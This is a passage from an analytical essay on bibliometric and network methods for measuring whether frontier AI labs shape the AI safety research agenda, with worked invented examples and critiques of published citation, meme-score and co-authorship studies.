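Here C is a number of citations, N_h is the number of papers in group h, and N is the number in the whole field. Labs wrote 10 per cent of the invented papers, so 200 of the funder-backed group's 2,000 citations should go to labs by chance. The actual number is 600, so the ratio is 3. The labs make 1,000 citations and 20 per cent of the papers are funder-backed, so 200 of those citations should go to the funder-backed group by chance. The actual number is also 200, so the ratio is 1. Ideas would seem to flow from labs to funder-backed researchers but not the other way.

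But people mostly cite work on their own topic, and mostly recent work. If labs publish a lot of recent interpretability research and funded researchers work on interpretability, the ratio will be high even if nobody cares where a paper comes from. The remedy is to sort the cited papers into cells by topic and year, work out the expected number within each cell s, and add up the results:

E(g→h) = Σ_s C(g→s) × N_hs / N_s

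The next table, also invented, splits the funder-backed group's 2,000 citations in this way.

| Cited papers | Number | Lab share | Citations from funder-backed papers | Expected to go to labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, recent | 200 | 25% | 1,200 | 300 |
| Interpretability, older | 100 | 20% | 400 | 80 |
| Robustness, recent | 300 | 6% | 300 | 18 |
| Robustness, older | 400 | 3% | 100 | 3 |
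| All | 1,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 401 |

The expected number doubles to 401, and the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5.

The corrected ratio of 1.5 is the better figure if the funded researchers chose to work on interpretability for their own reasons. If the labs drew them into it, the correction removes the influence the analyst is looking for, because the labs exerted it by affecting which topic the researchers chose. The corrected ratio can only detect a preference for lab papers among people who already work on the same topics.

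Chance also matters, because a few famous papers receive a large share of all citations. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, found that AI papers written only by company authors averaged 83.6 citations, almost five times the academic average. Their sample had about 1,500 such papers. Google's paper on the language model BERT had more than 15,000 citations, enough to add about 10 to the company average. The label-shuffling test for topic shares also works here if labels are shuffled only within each topic and year. If one paper receives half of the citations to labs, the shuffled ratios will vary widely, and a ratio of 1.5 may be unremarkable.

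Company papers seem to keep some citation advantage after adjustment for other factors. Färber and Tampakis describe an earlier study by Klinger and colleagues of about 90,000 AI preprints, in which papers with company authors received more citations even after adjustment for year, topic and the number of institutions involved.

### Citations by source of funding

These studies sort papers by employer, but Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) sorted them by funder in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*. Their preprint covers 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences from 2018 to 2022. The funding data come from Scopus, which takes them mainly from acknowledgements.

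Scopus supplied 78,333 funder names. One person reviewed the 4,206 names that occurred at least ten times and counted a funder as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit. This produced 382 corporate names, or 216 after merging variants such as "Amazon" and "Amazon Research". A program then searched the rarer names for close matches to those 216 and found another 2,754. The reviewed names make up 5 per cent of the list but 74 per cent of all funding mentions, so the method is reasonable for large funders. It is less suited to labs with an unusual legal form. The preprint elsewhere describes OpenAI as a non-profit, so applying the rule strictly would group OpenAI's grants with those of governments and charities.

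By this sorting, industry funded about 10 per cent of the papers, public and non-profit bodies funded 51 per cent, and the rest had no recorded funding. Gnewuch and Ruas introduce a Citation Preference Ratio, which is the ratio of observed to expected citations defined above, with all citing papers pooled and a correction only for group size. The ratio for industry-funded papers had passed 1 by 2021. The ratio for unfunded papers fell from 2019 onwards but stayed above industry's until 2022.

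These ratios seem inconsistent with the preprint's own averages. Industry-funded papers average 304 citations, papers with other funding average 171, and unfunded papers average 49. Dividing each by the overall average of about 135 gives 2.3, 1.3 and 0.4, which would put industry far ahead for the whole period. The two calculations may count different citing papers, but until someone reconciles them, the trend in the ratio is weak evidence that the field's preferences changed.

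Twelve per cent of industry-funded papers are highly cited, against 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of unfunded papers. A paper counts as highly cited if it has at least as many citations as the h-index of its group, which is the largest number h for which h papers in the group have at least h citations each. The industry group has an h-index of 570, equal to 12 per cent of its 4,801 papers. The h-index is 893 for the group with other funding and 380 for the unfunded group.

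Dividing the h-index by the number of papers also favours small groups, because the h-index tends to grow with roughly the square root of a group's size. By that rule of thumb, a random fifth of the papers with other funding would score about 8 per cent, twice as much as the full group, without being any better. Median citations are a fairer comparison. They are 86 for industry-funded papers, 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded ones, so industry's lead over other funders is about twofold instead of threefold. The preprint also reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and says that funding therefore accounts for 13.3 per cent of the variance. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 per cent.

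The preprint's title also claims that industry-funded research is more insular, but the figures do not support this. Gnewuch and Ruas measured insularity by taking the share of industry-funded papers' citations that go to other industry-funded papers and subtracting the average of that share over the three groups. The difference is 2 percentage points. Since the average includes industry itself, the gap between industry and the other two groups is about 3 points. Both of the other groups favour their own papers by a larger margin. Industry may still not be the most open of the three, because a group with only a tenth of the papers has less room for a large gap in percentage points. The claimed bias towards recent work is also small, at about three months' difference in the average age of the papers cited.

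For AI safety, the dataset's omissions are the bigger problem. It ends in 2022, before most of the growth in safety research. It also lacks NeurIPS, one of the three conferences in the LessWrong count, because the researchers could not find it in their edition of Scopus and replaced it with another conference. The dataset pools philanthropic with public funders, which puts a Coefficient Giving grantee in the same category as a German physicist on a state grant, so the study cannot distinguish a lab's influence from a philanthropy's. The three most frequent names in the wider citation network are the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, a British research council and the German Research Foundation.

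Gnewuch and Ruas have published their list of funder names along with their data and code, so another researcher could fix the last of these problems without collecting new papers. That researcher would recode the funders, giving philanthropies their own category, separating frontier labs from chipmakers and retailers, and treating Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving as one funder. They would also check the rare names by hand and set a rule for papers that thank both a lab and a philanthropy. This would produce a version of the invented table at the start with real data, though only for funding that authors acknowledge.

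### Phrases that pass from paper to paper

A citation ratio counts citations between groups but doesn't measure whether ideas spread through them. In *Inheritance patterns in citation networks reveal scientific memes*, Kuhn, Perc and Helbing (2014) analysed the text of papers as well as their citations. They define a scientific meme as a short piece of text that reappears in papers citing those that contain it. Their method compares how often a phrase passes from a cited paper to a citing one with how often it appears in papers that cite no paper containing it.

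For a phrase m, let d(→m) be the number of papers that cite at least one paper containing the phrase, and d(m→m) the number of those that contain it themselves. Let d(→not m) be the number of papers that cite no paper containing the phrase, and d(m→not m) the number of those that use it anyway. Then

sticking factor = d(m→m) / d(→m)

sparking factor = d(m→not m) / d(→not m)

meme score = f_m × sticking factor / sparking factor

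where f_m is the share of all papers that contain the phrase. A word such as "method" is common but appears just as readily without a citation, so its sticking and sparking factors are similar and dividing one by the other gives about 1. A specialised term that people use almost only when they cite earlier work on it gets a much larger value.

*Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how to calculate a phrase's meme score with six papers. Papers 1, 2 and 3 contain the phrase. Papers 2, 4 and 5 cite a paper that contains it, but only paper 2 repeats it, so the sticking factor is 1/3. Papers 1, 3 and 6 cite no such paper, yet 1 and 3 contain the phrase, so the sparking factor is 2/3. Half of the six papers contain the phrase, so the meme score is 1/2 × (1/3 ÷ 2/3) = 1/4.

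Kuhn and colleagues tested the score on almost half a million physics papers. As a null model, they rewired the citations at random while keeping the papers in chronological order. About 1.4 million phrases scored above zero in the real network, but only 89,356 did in a typical randomised one. The top phrases included "graphene", "dark energy" and "carbon nanotubes". Two annotators agreed that 81 per cent of a set of high-scoring phrases were important physics concepts, compared with 25 per cent of randomly drawn phrases.

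So the score picks out real concepts, and these follow citations far more closely than expected by chance. But authors did not necessarily get the concepts from the papers they cite. A physicist who has already decided to study graphene will use the word and cite earlier graphene papers. Similarly, a doctoral student may decide to work on sparse autoencoders and only then look up what Anthropic has published about them.

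To compare groups, Giziński and colleagues introduced the conditioned sticking factor, which counts only citations to papers with a given affiliation a:

σ(m, a) = d(m→m, a) / d(→m, a)

If papers 1 and 3 in the example come from Big Tech, then papers 2 and 5 cite a Big Tech paper containing the phrase, and only paper 2 repeats it, so the factor is 1/2. *Big Missing Data* (2017) had split phrase propagation by the gender of the cited authors. Giziński and colleagues did not split the sparking factor, because a phrase missing from the Big Tech papers in a reference list may well appear in the others.

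Giziński and colleagues' formula differs from Kuhn and colleagues' original in two places. They define the denominator of f_m as the number of memes rather than the number of papers, which looks like a wording slip because the six-paper example follows the original. They also drop a small constant, usually 3, that Kuhn and colleagues add to every count except d(m→m) to keep rare phrases from scoring highly by chance. Instead, they require a phrase to occur more than 20 times. Words such as "paper" and "results" still passed this filter, and Giziński and colleagues suggest that the constant would have removed them. That is doubtful, because Kuhn and colleagues say the constant mostly lowers the scores of rare phrases.

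### Which group's ideas spread best

Giziński and colleagues began with 557,681 articles that matched AI keywords. Removing those without identifiers, citation data or affiliations left 166,455 papers, none later than 2020. They defined Big Tech as 17 companies with high market values, among them Google, Microsoft, IBM, Siemens and Samsung. Nearly 98 per cent of the papers were purely academic by their definition, and about 0.5 per cent, or some 800 papers, were purely Big Tech. The rest had mixed teams. These papers were the least likely to have no citations, at 54 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for purely Big Tech papers and 65 per cent for purely academic ones.

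Of more than 1.7 million phrases, 251 passed the thresholds for a top meme. Three experts sorted these by subject and found 70 medical terms, 23 phrases about security and 20 names of algorithms. Another 50 were unrelated or meaningless, so about 80 per cent of the list was usable. "Fairness" was among the phrases that spread especially well.

The abstract concludes that the most contagious ideas seem equally distributed among Big Tech, academia and mixed teams, and that talk of Big Tech domination is therefore too simple. This conclusion is based on a comparison of all conditioned sticking factors above zero, which found no significant difference between Big Tech and academia. Mixed teams did differ from pure Big Tech, so "equally" is a slight overstatement. The comparison also uses different phrases for each group. Academics write about far more subjects, and their average depends on which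 phrases are included.

Giziński and colleagues also compared the groups on the same phrases. A phrase was most likely to reappear in a citing paper if the cited paper came from Big Tech. Companies in general ranked second, and academic authorship lowered the chance. This matched comparison is more relevant to agenda influence because it holds the idea fixed and varies only who wrote about it. The study therefore supports scepticism about Big Tech's influence less than its abstract suggests.

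Even the matched result may be inflated, because there are so few Big Tech papers that many factors must rest on a handful of citations. If only two papers cite a Big Tech paper containing the phrase, the factor can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The first comparison left out zeros, which in this example would keep only the high values, 0.5 and 1. If the matched comparison did the same, Big Tech's lead is partly an artefact of small numbers.

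Many papers also cite several groups, and each group gets credit for the phrase. The invented numbers below are for papers that cite earlier work containing "sparse autoencoder".

| Earlier work cited | Papers | Papers that use the phrase | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both a lab paper and a university paper | 60 | 50 | 83% |
| A lab paper only | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| A university paper only | 140 | 30 | 21% |

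The conditioned sticking factor is 60/100, or 0.6, for labs and 80/200, or 0.4, for universities. Among papers that cite only one of the two groups, the factors are nearly equal. The labs' overall factor is higher because papers mainly about sparse autoencoders cite both groups, and these papers make up a larger share of the labs' smaller total.

For AI safety, the study is mostly useful as a demonstration of method. Its Big Tech list includes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, its data end before ChatGPT's release, and it has no category for funders. One of its tables counts non-profit institutions as academia. Researchers could repeat the calculation on a recent safety corpus with labs, philanthropic grantees and others as the groups, but the small number of lab papers would again be the main difficulty.

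### Influence without citations

Many important AI safety documents, such as forum posts and system cards, have no reliable citation record. The document influence model needs only their texts and dates. Gerrish and Blei (2010) introduced it in *A Language-based Approach to Measuring Scholarly Impact*, building on Blei's earlier dynamic topic model, in which each topic's vocabulary changes over time. Their idea is that an influential paper uses words that its field then uses more.

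In a version with a single topic, let β_t hold a number for each word at time t, with higher numbers for more frequent words. The document influence model keeps the random drift and adds a push from each paper:

β_(t+1) = β_t + exp(−β_t) × Σ_d (w_d × ℓ_d) + noise

Here w_d counts how often each word occurs in paper d, and ℓ_d is that paper's influence score. The term exp(−β_t) makes a paper's effect stronger for words that were rare. Fitting the model finds the scores that best account for the observed changes in word use, which amounts to regressing each period's change on the words of the papers just before it. With several topics, each paper gets a separate score for each topic.

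Gerrish and Blei tested the model on 7,561 computational linguistics articles and on long runs of two general science journals, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. At best, the scores correlated with citation counts at 0.37 for computational linguistics, 0.28 for *Nature* and 0.20 for the *Proceedings*. The correlations fell below 0.02 when they shuffled the publication dates, so they depended on the order in which the articles appeared. The full model did clearly better than a much simpler score only in computational linguistics. The simpler score, based on how much more common a paper's words became after publication, reached 0.20 for computational linguistics, 0.26 for *Nature* and 0.20 for the *Proceedings*.

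In that corpus, a 1993 paper that introduced IBM's statistical models of translation was the second most cited article and ranked 6th for influence. The most cited article described the Penn Treebank, a large collection of sentences with their grammar marked up. Much later research depended on this article, but it ranked only 2,569th for influence because it described a new resource in conventional language. A lab whose main contribution is a model or a tool could get a low influence score for the same reason.

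The model can also score a document as influential because it was well timed. The highest-scoring of 34,418 *Nature* articles was a short 1969 column about a bill on funding for postgraduate education. Gerrish and Blei praise it for anticipating a shift in how people discussed science and education, but a shift that the column anticipated would have happened without it. If a lab writes about a trend six months before everyone else, the model will attribute the trend to the lab, even when a common shock moved the whole field.

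*Measuring discursive influence across scholarship* (Gerow, Hu and colleagues, 2018) extends the earlier model so that a paper's influence score depends on its author, institution and journal as well as its words. In a ten-topic model of computational linguistics papers, this raised the correlation between influence scores and citations from 0.22 to 0.28. For each topic, the model estimates how much an affiliation adds to a paper's influence, which allows organisations to be compared directly. It can also simulate how the topic would have developed without a given paper. This simulation estimates the missing term in the definition of influence, but it is only as good as the model.

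If "lab" and "philanthropic grant" replaced the institutions, the same method would estimate how much each adds to influence within interpretability or any other topic, and it could include Anthropic's web posts. The obstacle is the field's short history. The physics collection in that study spans 102 years, but a safety corpus starting in 2019 has fewer than ten yearly steps, and shorter steps would contain few papers.

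*Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence* (Soni, Bamman and Eisenstein, 2022) covers a shorter timescale. The researchers look for words that become more common or change meaning, and fit a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. A paper's linguistic influence in its first two years predicted its citations over the next three, even when its early citations and topic were also used as predictors. For AI safety, this is more practical than a method that needs decades of text, although early use of a fashionable word would still look like influence.

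### Why papers cite labs

All the citation measures treat a citation as a sign that one paper affected another. But authors also cite a lab because they used its product, because its work is good, or because everyone else does.

Tool use is the easiest of these to recognise. A paper that tests a lab's chatbot will cite the report released with that chatbot, whatever the paper is about. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of the paper for PyTorch, Meta's widely used machine learning library, which both academic and industry papers cite. In the invented example, suppose that 250 of the 600 citations from funder-backed papers to labs only name the model under test, that all 250 fall under recent interpretability, and that no other group receives citations of this kind. Removing them leaves 350 citations to labs and lowers the expected number to about 339. The ratio of actual to expected citations,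 which was 3 before correcting for topic and 1.5 after, falls to 1.03.

Deleting every citation to a lab's models or tools would go too far, because some of them can reflect real influence on the agenda. A study of a particular model's internal features may exist only because a lab released the tools for it. A study that compares six chatbots, on the other hand, would have used a different one if a lab had withheld its model. An analyst would have to read a sample of papers and judge whether the research question depends on the lab's product.

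Quality is harder to separate from influence, because a lab can move a field by producing good ideas. Separating them requires judging whether the lab made the idea possible. Gnewuch and Ruas point out that companies often recruit students and professors who bring an established citation network with them. If a well-known interpretability researcher joins a lab and writes the paper she would have written at her university, this selection raises the lab's citation count without changing the research agenda. Färber and Tampakis cite a study of five AI conferences from 2004 to 2016 that found company and academic papers to be of comparable quality, so quality may not explain all of industry's more recent lead.

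Other citations are ceremonial. According to Gerow and colleagues, authors also cite to show that they belong to a community, to reveal an alliance or to satisfy reviewers. Gerow and colleagues describe "must cite" papers, which receive many citations but have little effect on later language. Authors who stay in one narrow field for years write a disproportionate share of these papers. In AI safety, ceremonial citations are likely to appear in opening paragraphs that say advanced AI may be dangerous and refer to the same few lab documents.

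One way to detect ceremonial citations is to check whether the citing authors changed how they write. *A computational case study of Günter Blobel's idea of protein topogenesis* compared papers from the 1980s that cited Blobel, a cell biologist, with papers that did not. Authors who discussed his 1980 paper adopted the language of his definitions more than the technical terms he had coined. By the mid-to-late 1980s, that language had spread to the wider community. An analyst could make the same comparison for a lab's research agenda. If citing and non-citing authors use similar language both before and after the agenda appears, the citations are probably ceremonial.

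Another measure, the disruption index, is high when later papers cite a work but not the older work it built on, and low when they cite both. Chow and Poon, in *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, calculated it for 399,881 AI papers from 2010 to 2021. This was an undergraduate project, which they summarised on a University of Hong Kong library blog. After adjustment, industry papers had a 19.3 per cent chance of being among the most cited tenth of their year, compared with 9.4 per cent for academic papers. Industry papers were less likely to be among the most disruptive tenth, at 7.8 per cent compared with 10.3 per cent for academic papers.

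This result fits the view that company papers attract attention more than they redirect research. It is more surprising because people who cite a paper only for its software rarely cite that paper's references, which should raise industry's disruption scores. But the index measures breaks with earlier work, and a lab can also influence an agenda by drawing more people into an existing line of research. Interpretability was already a topic when Anthropic took it up, so a lab paper that led hundreds of researchers to work on it could still have a low disruption score.

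## Co-authorship and affiliation networks

Co-authorship is better evidence than citation that one person had the chance to change another's topic, because people who write a paper together have usually discussed what to study, while a researcher can cite a lab's paper without having met anyone who works there. However, co-authorship doesn't show who influenced whom. A paper by a lab employee and a professor leaves the same record whichever of them proposed the subject.

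### From papers to a network

To build a co-authorship network, an analyst treats each author as a node and links every pair who have written a paper together. In an invented example with six authors, Ann and Ben work at a lab and have written three papers together. Ben wrote another with Cy, who was then at the lab and later moved to a university. Cy wrote a paper there with Dee and Eli, and Dee and Eli later wrote one with Fay. These six papers produce seven links.

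Analysts usually weight the links, because two people who write a paper as a pair probably work more closely than two of fifty co-authors. For a paper with n authors, a common rule from the physicist Mark Newman adds 1/(n − 1) to the link between each pair. Another rule adds 1/√(n − 1), which reduces the weight less for papers with many authors. Under this second rule, the link between Ann and Ben has a weight of 3, Dee and Eli's has 1.41, Ben and Cy's has 1, and the other four have 0.71 each.

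Betweenness centrality measures how often an author lies on the shortest route between two others. Every route from Ann or Ben to Dee, Eli or Fay passes through Cy, so Cy scores 6, one point for each of the 2 × 3 pairs. When two routes tie for shortest, as from Cy to Fay through either Dee or Eli, each intermediary gets half a point.

Eigenvector centrality is high for authors whose collaborators also have high scores. Author i's score x_i satisfies

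x_i = (1/λ) Σ_j A_ij x_j

where A_ij is the weight of the link between i and j (zero if they have none), and λ is the largest number for which the equations have a solution other than all zeros. The table sets the top score to 1.

| Author | Employer | Links | Betweenness | Eigenvector, all links equal | Eigenvector, weighted links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Lab | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| Ben | Lab | 2 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
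| Cy | Lab, then university | 3 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Dee | University | 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Eli | University | 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Fay | University | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

Cy is the main bridge. Dee and Eli have the highest eigenvector centrality if all links count equally, but Ann and Ben overtake them if links are weighted by the number of joint papers, because they wrote three together. A productive lab whose staff mostly write with each other can therefore appear at the centre of a field or at its edge, depending on whether the analyst gives repeated collaboration extra weight.

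Homophily, the tendency of similar authors to link to each other, is often measured as the share of links that stay within a group. If Cy counts as a university author, six of the seven links join people in the same sector, so homophily is 86 per cent. Some of that would occur by chance, since most of the authors work at universities. Assortativity corrects for this:

r = (h − e) / (1 − e)

Here h is the observed homophily and e is the value expected if authors kept the same number of links but formed them at random. The seven links have 14 ends, of which lab authors hold 3 and university authors 11, so e = (3/14)² + (11/14)² = 0.663 and r = (0.857 − 0.663)/(1 − 0.663) = 0.58. An r of 0 means that authors form links without regard to sector, and 1 means that they link only within their own sector. Counting Cy as a lab author lowers r to 0.42, so the classification of one person who changed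 jobs can noticeably affect the result in a small network.

### A network of 200 safety papers

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Anna Thieser and another doctoral student in the social sciences mapped co-authorship in AI safety and asked readers to check the data. Their corpus has 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. They chose the papers by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, starting from landmark papers and checking their selection against four reading lists, including the syllabus of Boaz Barak's AI safety course at Harvard.

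More than 95 per cent of the authors belong to a single connected network. Fewer than 10 per cent list different affiliations on different papers, but they make up more than 60 per cent of the top quarter by betweenness. Most of them changed sector in mid-career; fewer were graduate students who left for a lab or non-profit after their first papers.

Part of this result follows from how betweenness and movers are defined. An author with only one paper always has a betweenness of zero, because that author's collaborators all share the paper and are already directly linked. Such an author also can't be a mover, because movers list different affiliations on different papers. With 1,815 authors and 200 papers, most authors probably appear only once. A fairer test would compare movers with other authors who have the same number of papers.

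Thieser and her colleague also linked institutions through co-authored papers. A paper with *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another adds ln(1 + *ab*) to their link, so five authors from each add 3.26, while nine from one and one from the other add 2.30. Elite universities have the highest eigenvector centrality in this network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but rank much lower, which the students attribute to insularity.

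The co-authorship network describes reasonably well how the labs collaborate, but it is weak evidence about their influence. A paper written entirely inside Anthropic creates no link between institutions, however many people read it. Anthropic would be isolated in this network even if every other safety researcher followed its agenda, as long as none of them wrote papers with its staff. The labs' large citation counts suggest that many people do read their papers.

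The institutional network has an assortativity of 0.087, apparently measured by type of institution. The students take this near-zero value as a sign that collaboration between different kinds of institution may hold the field together. Competition between labs would also lower the figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labs never write with rival labs and hold 20 per cent of the link ends, while universities hold the rest. Then 60 per cent of links stay within a sector, all of them between universities, compared with 68 per cent expected by chance, which gives an assortativity of −0.25. A low value can therefore mean that labs avoid writing with each other, even if universities and labs are not especially close.

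Thieser and her colleague describe AI safety as a "trading zone", where institutions from different sectors exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while keeping their autonomy. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* instead describes overlapping groups that form one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In a trading zone, a university group might accept a lab's computing time and still choose its own research questions, whereas members of one community might adopt the same questions without anyone offering them anything. A connected network with low assortativity fits both descriptions.

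### The objections to the corpus

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of the fellowship programme MATS, wrote that 200 papers seemed "quite small". He said that MATS alone had contributed to about 185, and that adding papers from similar organisations would bring the total to perhaps 400 or 500. He also suggested that universities might look central because fellowships draw mentors from other institutions. Kidd has an interest in making fellowships more visible, but the objection is sound, and the students agreed that some of the universities' centrality could be an artefact. A fellow may, for example, list only a graduate programme as an affiliation. The students said they would check how many authors with several affiliations were mentors or had other fellowship connections.

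Another commenter noted that the corpus reflects the tastes of the people who compiled the reading lists, and proposed adding citations. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200 papers, alone has about 5,000 citing papers. Thieser replied that they had considered this but found no convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age, and that a citation is more ambiguous than co-authorship. She added that they were studying "collaboration structure rather than influence", so citing the network as proof that universities set the agenda goes beyond what its makers claim.

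The students agreed that a larger, less selective corpus would be an important check and said they planned to use one eventually. They also want a comparison field, to see whether the pattern is specific to AI safety. One commenter was interested in seeing similar maps of AI capabilities research, while the students had originally thought of a more distant field, such as blockchain mechanism design.

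*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology conference paper from August 2026, appears to come from the same project. Its abstract repeats the claim that people with hybrid credentials "stitch together" academic and for-profit institutions. It still describes the corpus as purposive and gives no new figures, so the same objections apply.

The choice of papers may matter a great deal, because other observers see universities as less central to the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. Much of that ecosystem's output is blog posts and fellowship projects, which a canon of well-known papers is likely to underrepresent.

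### Safety and ethics at twelve conferences

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) built a larger network with explicit selection rules, but to study a different divide. They asked how far AI safety researchers collaborate with AI ethics researchers. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a Gemini model to remove papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

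Each paper's score is the share of its keyword matches that are safety keywords, and an author's score is calculated from all their papers combined. The author network covers only the 4,564 people with at least two papers. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5 per cent go to another safety author. For ethics authors, the share is 68.2 per cent. Overall homophily, the share of all links that join two authors in the same group, is 83.1 per cent.

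The overall share of within-group links can be higher than either group's share because a link between the groups counts in both groups' totals but only once in the overall total. Suppose 100 links connect safety authors to ethics authors. They are 26.5 per cent of the links involving safety authors, so there are 100 × 73.5/26.5 = 277 links within safety. They are also 31.8 per cent of the links involving ethics authors, so there are 100 × 68.2/31.8 = 214 links within ethics. That makes 491 within-group links out of 591, or 83.1 per cent. The same calculation reproduces the 71.2 per cent that Roytburg and Miller report for a second network, in which the nodes are papers and the links are shared authors.

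With these proportions, about 51 per cent of links would stay within a group by chance, which gives an assortativity of 0.66. The divide between safety and ethics is therefore much larger than the divide between institutions, which has an assortativity of 0.087.

Roytburg and Miller are less clear about how they label each author. They write that the within-group links join authors "exclusively focused" on one subject. But an author with only safety papers can never share a paper with an author who has only ethics papers, so homophily among such authors would be 100 per cent by definition. The homophily figure of 83.1 per cent must depend on some cut-off, which they do not state, for assigning authors with mixed records (51 per cent of the network) to one side or the other.

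The labels also come from the same papers as the links, so co-authors would tend to share a label even if people chose collaborators without regard to subject. In an invented example, each author has three papers, and half of all papers are about safety. Two people who share a safety paper each need only one more to count as safety authors, which happens three times out of four. They will have the same label in (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for two strangers. The real excess over chance is much larger than in this example, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole divide, but the size of the divide is uncertain. An analyst could avoid the problem by labelling authors by the papers they wrote before the collaboration.

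### What the null models change

Roytburg and Miller compared their results with two null models, which show what a measure would be if labels or links were random. The first keeps every link and shuffles the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The second keeps each author's number of links but rewires those links at random. They ran each model 1,000 times, and the observed homophily was significantly higher than in both.

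The null models give less support to the claim that a small elite connects the safety and ethics communities. The 1 per cent of authors with the most links lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between a safety author and an ethics author. The table gives this share and the equivalent for the top 5 per cent.

| Share of cross-group paths through | Observed | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
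|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5 per cent of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

With shuffled labels, the same 1 per cent still carry 52.9 per cent of the paths, so the divide between safety and ethics accounts for only about 5 of the 58 percentage points. Most of the concentration occurs because a few prolific people lie on the paths to almost everyone, whatever their labels. If links were random, these people would still carry 38.3 per cent of the paths because they have so many collaborators.

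Roytburg and Miller also call the connections fragile because the share of cross-group paths carried by the top 1 per cent falls to zero after they remove the 100 best-connected authors, but it falls to zero in both null models too. The top 5 per cent still carry 81.8 per cent of these paths after the removal, compared with 77.5 per cent under shuffled labels and 44.2 per cent under rewiring. This measure therefore declines more slowly in the real network than in either null model, contrary to their statement that connectivity drops faster.

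Their test of distance is better evidence for a divide. Of safety-ethics pairs, 16.9 per cent are within five steps of each other, against 21.5 per cent when labels are assigned at random. However, the figure is 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers and 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety researchers. A typical ethics researcher is thus slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher, which suggests that ethics is a loose collection of groups as well as a separate community.

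A claim that a handful of lab employees connect the whole field would need the same test, because a few people will connect almost any co-authorship network.

### Repeating the test with labs and funders

The conference version of Roytburg and Miller's paper links to their code and filtered data, so another researcher could keep the papers and replace the labels. That researcher would first need to find out where each author worked when each paper appeared. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) did this for 20,549 papers from two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, because existing databases lacked many of the affiliations.

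One study extracted affiliations from PDF files with a program called GROBID and matched 22,408 of the 25,581 distinct affiliation strings to a public register of research organisations. Three automatic methods sorted the unmatched names into academia or industry, and disputed cases took about 35 hours to check by hand. The study found that 1,919 papers, or 9 per cent, had authors from both sectors.

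Their categories would need changing for AI safety. They count only companies as industry, so an independent safety non-profit funded by philanthropic grants is classed as academia. Repeating the analysis would require at least four groups: labs, other companies, universities and independent non-profits. Each label would also need a date, so that people who change jobs also change group.

The analyst would take funder labels from grant lists or the acknowledgements in earlier papers. If the labels came from the joint paper, every co-author of a paper that acknowledges funding from Coefficient Giving would be labelled a grantee, and grantees would appear to collaborate mostly with each other because they had shared that paper. A university researcher with a philanthropic grant and a part-time post at a lab would belong to both groups. Such people would need their own category, since assigning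 them to one group would hide the overlap the analyst wants to measure.

The null model would also need to be stricter. Researchers in any field often write with nearby colleagues, so a test that shuffles lab labels among individuals would probably show significant homophily even if labs were no more insular than university departments. It would be better to swap labels between whole institutions of similar size, and to shuffle funding labels only among authors with the same topic, year and number of papers.

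If the rerun found that philanthropic grantees co-author papers with lab staff twice as often as comparable researchers do, that would identify a possible channel of influence. But people who already share the labs' interests may be more likely both to win grants and to meet lab staff. Yamauchi and Katsurai also give a reason to doubt that the channel has much effect. They found that papers co-written by industry and academic researchers did not differ significantly in content from other papers. Their sample covers AI in general from 2010 to 2023, so the result may not hold for safety.

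### Why similarity between collaborators does not prove influence

Suppose a doctoral student writes a paper on interpretability with someone at a lab, then leaves robustness to work on interpretability full time. The lab may have changed her mind, or she may have sought out the lab because she was already losing interest in robustness. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that data on links and behaviour generally cannot separate these explanations if an unrecorded trait affects both links and behaviour. They call influence that passes along a link "contagion".

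The student's unrecorded trait is her curiosity about how models work. The argument has three steps:

1. The lab researcher's earlier papers on interpretability indicate that the researcher has this curiosity.
2. The researcher's curiosity indicates that the student probably has it too, because shared curiosity makes two people likelier to write together.
3. The student's curiosity makes a later move to interpretability more likely.

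A student's curiosity about a topic can lead her both to co-author with a lab researcher who works on it and to study it herself later. The researcher's past work then predicts her future work even if the collaboration had no effect on her. More years of data do not remove this problem. Measuring more characteristics helps only if they capture the part of her curiosity that affected either her choice of co-author or her choice of topic.

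The table shows how large such an error can be. It describes 200 hypothetical students, half of whom were already interested in interpretability. Collaboration has no effect on any of them.

| Prior interest | Wrote with a lab | Of these, changed topic | Did not write with a lab | Of these, changed topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (100) | 60 | 30 (50%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| No (100) | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |
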